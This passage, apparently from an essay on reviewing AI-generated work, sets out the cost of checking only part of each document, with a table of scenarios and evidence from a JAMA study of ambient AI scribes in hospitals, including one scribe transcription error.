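Skipping half the checks raises the saving from 10 minutes per document to 30. In the earlier example, a firm produces 10,000 documents, 200 of which contain a serious error, each costing $50,000, and a full check catches 90% of them. Checking a random half of the statements catches 45%, so 110 errors go out instead of 20. The firm saves about 3,300 more hours but loses an extra $4.5 million. That is about $1,350 for each extra hour saved, and few professionals' time is worth that much.

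A common reply is that reviewers don't have to choose at random. They can concentrate on the claims most likely to be wrong or to do harm, such as quotations, doses and loan covenants. How well this works depends on what share of the serious errors are in the half they check:

| What the reviewer checks | Time saved per document | Serious errors that go out | Extra cost per extra hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
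| Everything | 10 minutes | 20 | – |
| A random half | 30 minutes | 110 | $1,350 |
| A half containing 70% of the errors | 30 minutes | 74 | $810 |
| A half containing 90% of the errors | 30 minutes | 38 | $270 |

For a professional whose time is worth $400 an hour, only the last option pays. The reply is therefore right in principle, but it works only with a very good way of predicting where the errors are. It also doesn't apply to court filings, where lawyers must verify every authority regardless of cost. It suits work like the contract summaries in the ABA's opinion, where the duty allows some judgment.

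Evidence on ambient scribes suggests that they save little time. A *JAMA* study at five American hospitals compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. RheumNow's *Modest Benefits with AI Scribes on EHR Documentation* (2026) reports that users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a fall of about 10%. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is 48 seconds per patient. Total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes, and time spent in it outside working hours did not differ significantly.

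These figures should already include most of the time doctors spent correcting drafts, since they do that in the record system. Only 32% of users used a scribe for more than half of their visits. Their documentation time fell by three times as much, but they may have been the people whose work suited the tool best. Users saw half a patient more per week, which brought in an extra $167 a month per clinician. A hospital has to weigh that against the price of the software.

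The reported results do not cover the accuracy of the notes, so some of the saving could have come from lighter checking. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor at UConn Health, argues in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that reviewing the notes takes up the time saved. The *JAMA* figures suggest that this is slightly too pessimistic on average. She also warns that employers who expect greater efficiency may give doctors more work, leaving less time for review. In that case a hospital would gradually move from full to partial checking without anyone deciding to.

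Andrews describes an error that selective review could miss. A patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. A reviewer concentrating on drugs and allergies would probably skip a line about diet. This mistake may be harmless, but serious ones can also appear in parts of the note that look safe.

An organisation that checks selectively therefore needs to sample what it normally skips. In the table's best case, the unchecked halves of the 10,000 documents contain 20 serious errors. Checking the unchecked halves of 500 documents would use 5% of the extra hours saved and should find about one error. If the risky half contained only 70% of the errors, the same sample should find about three.
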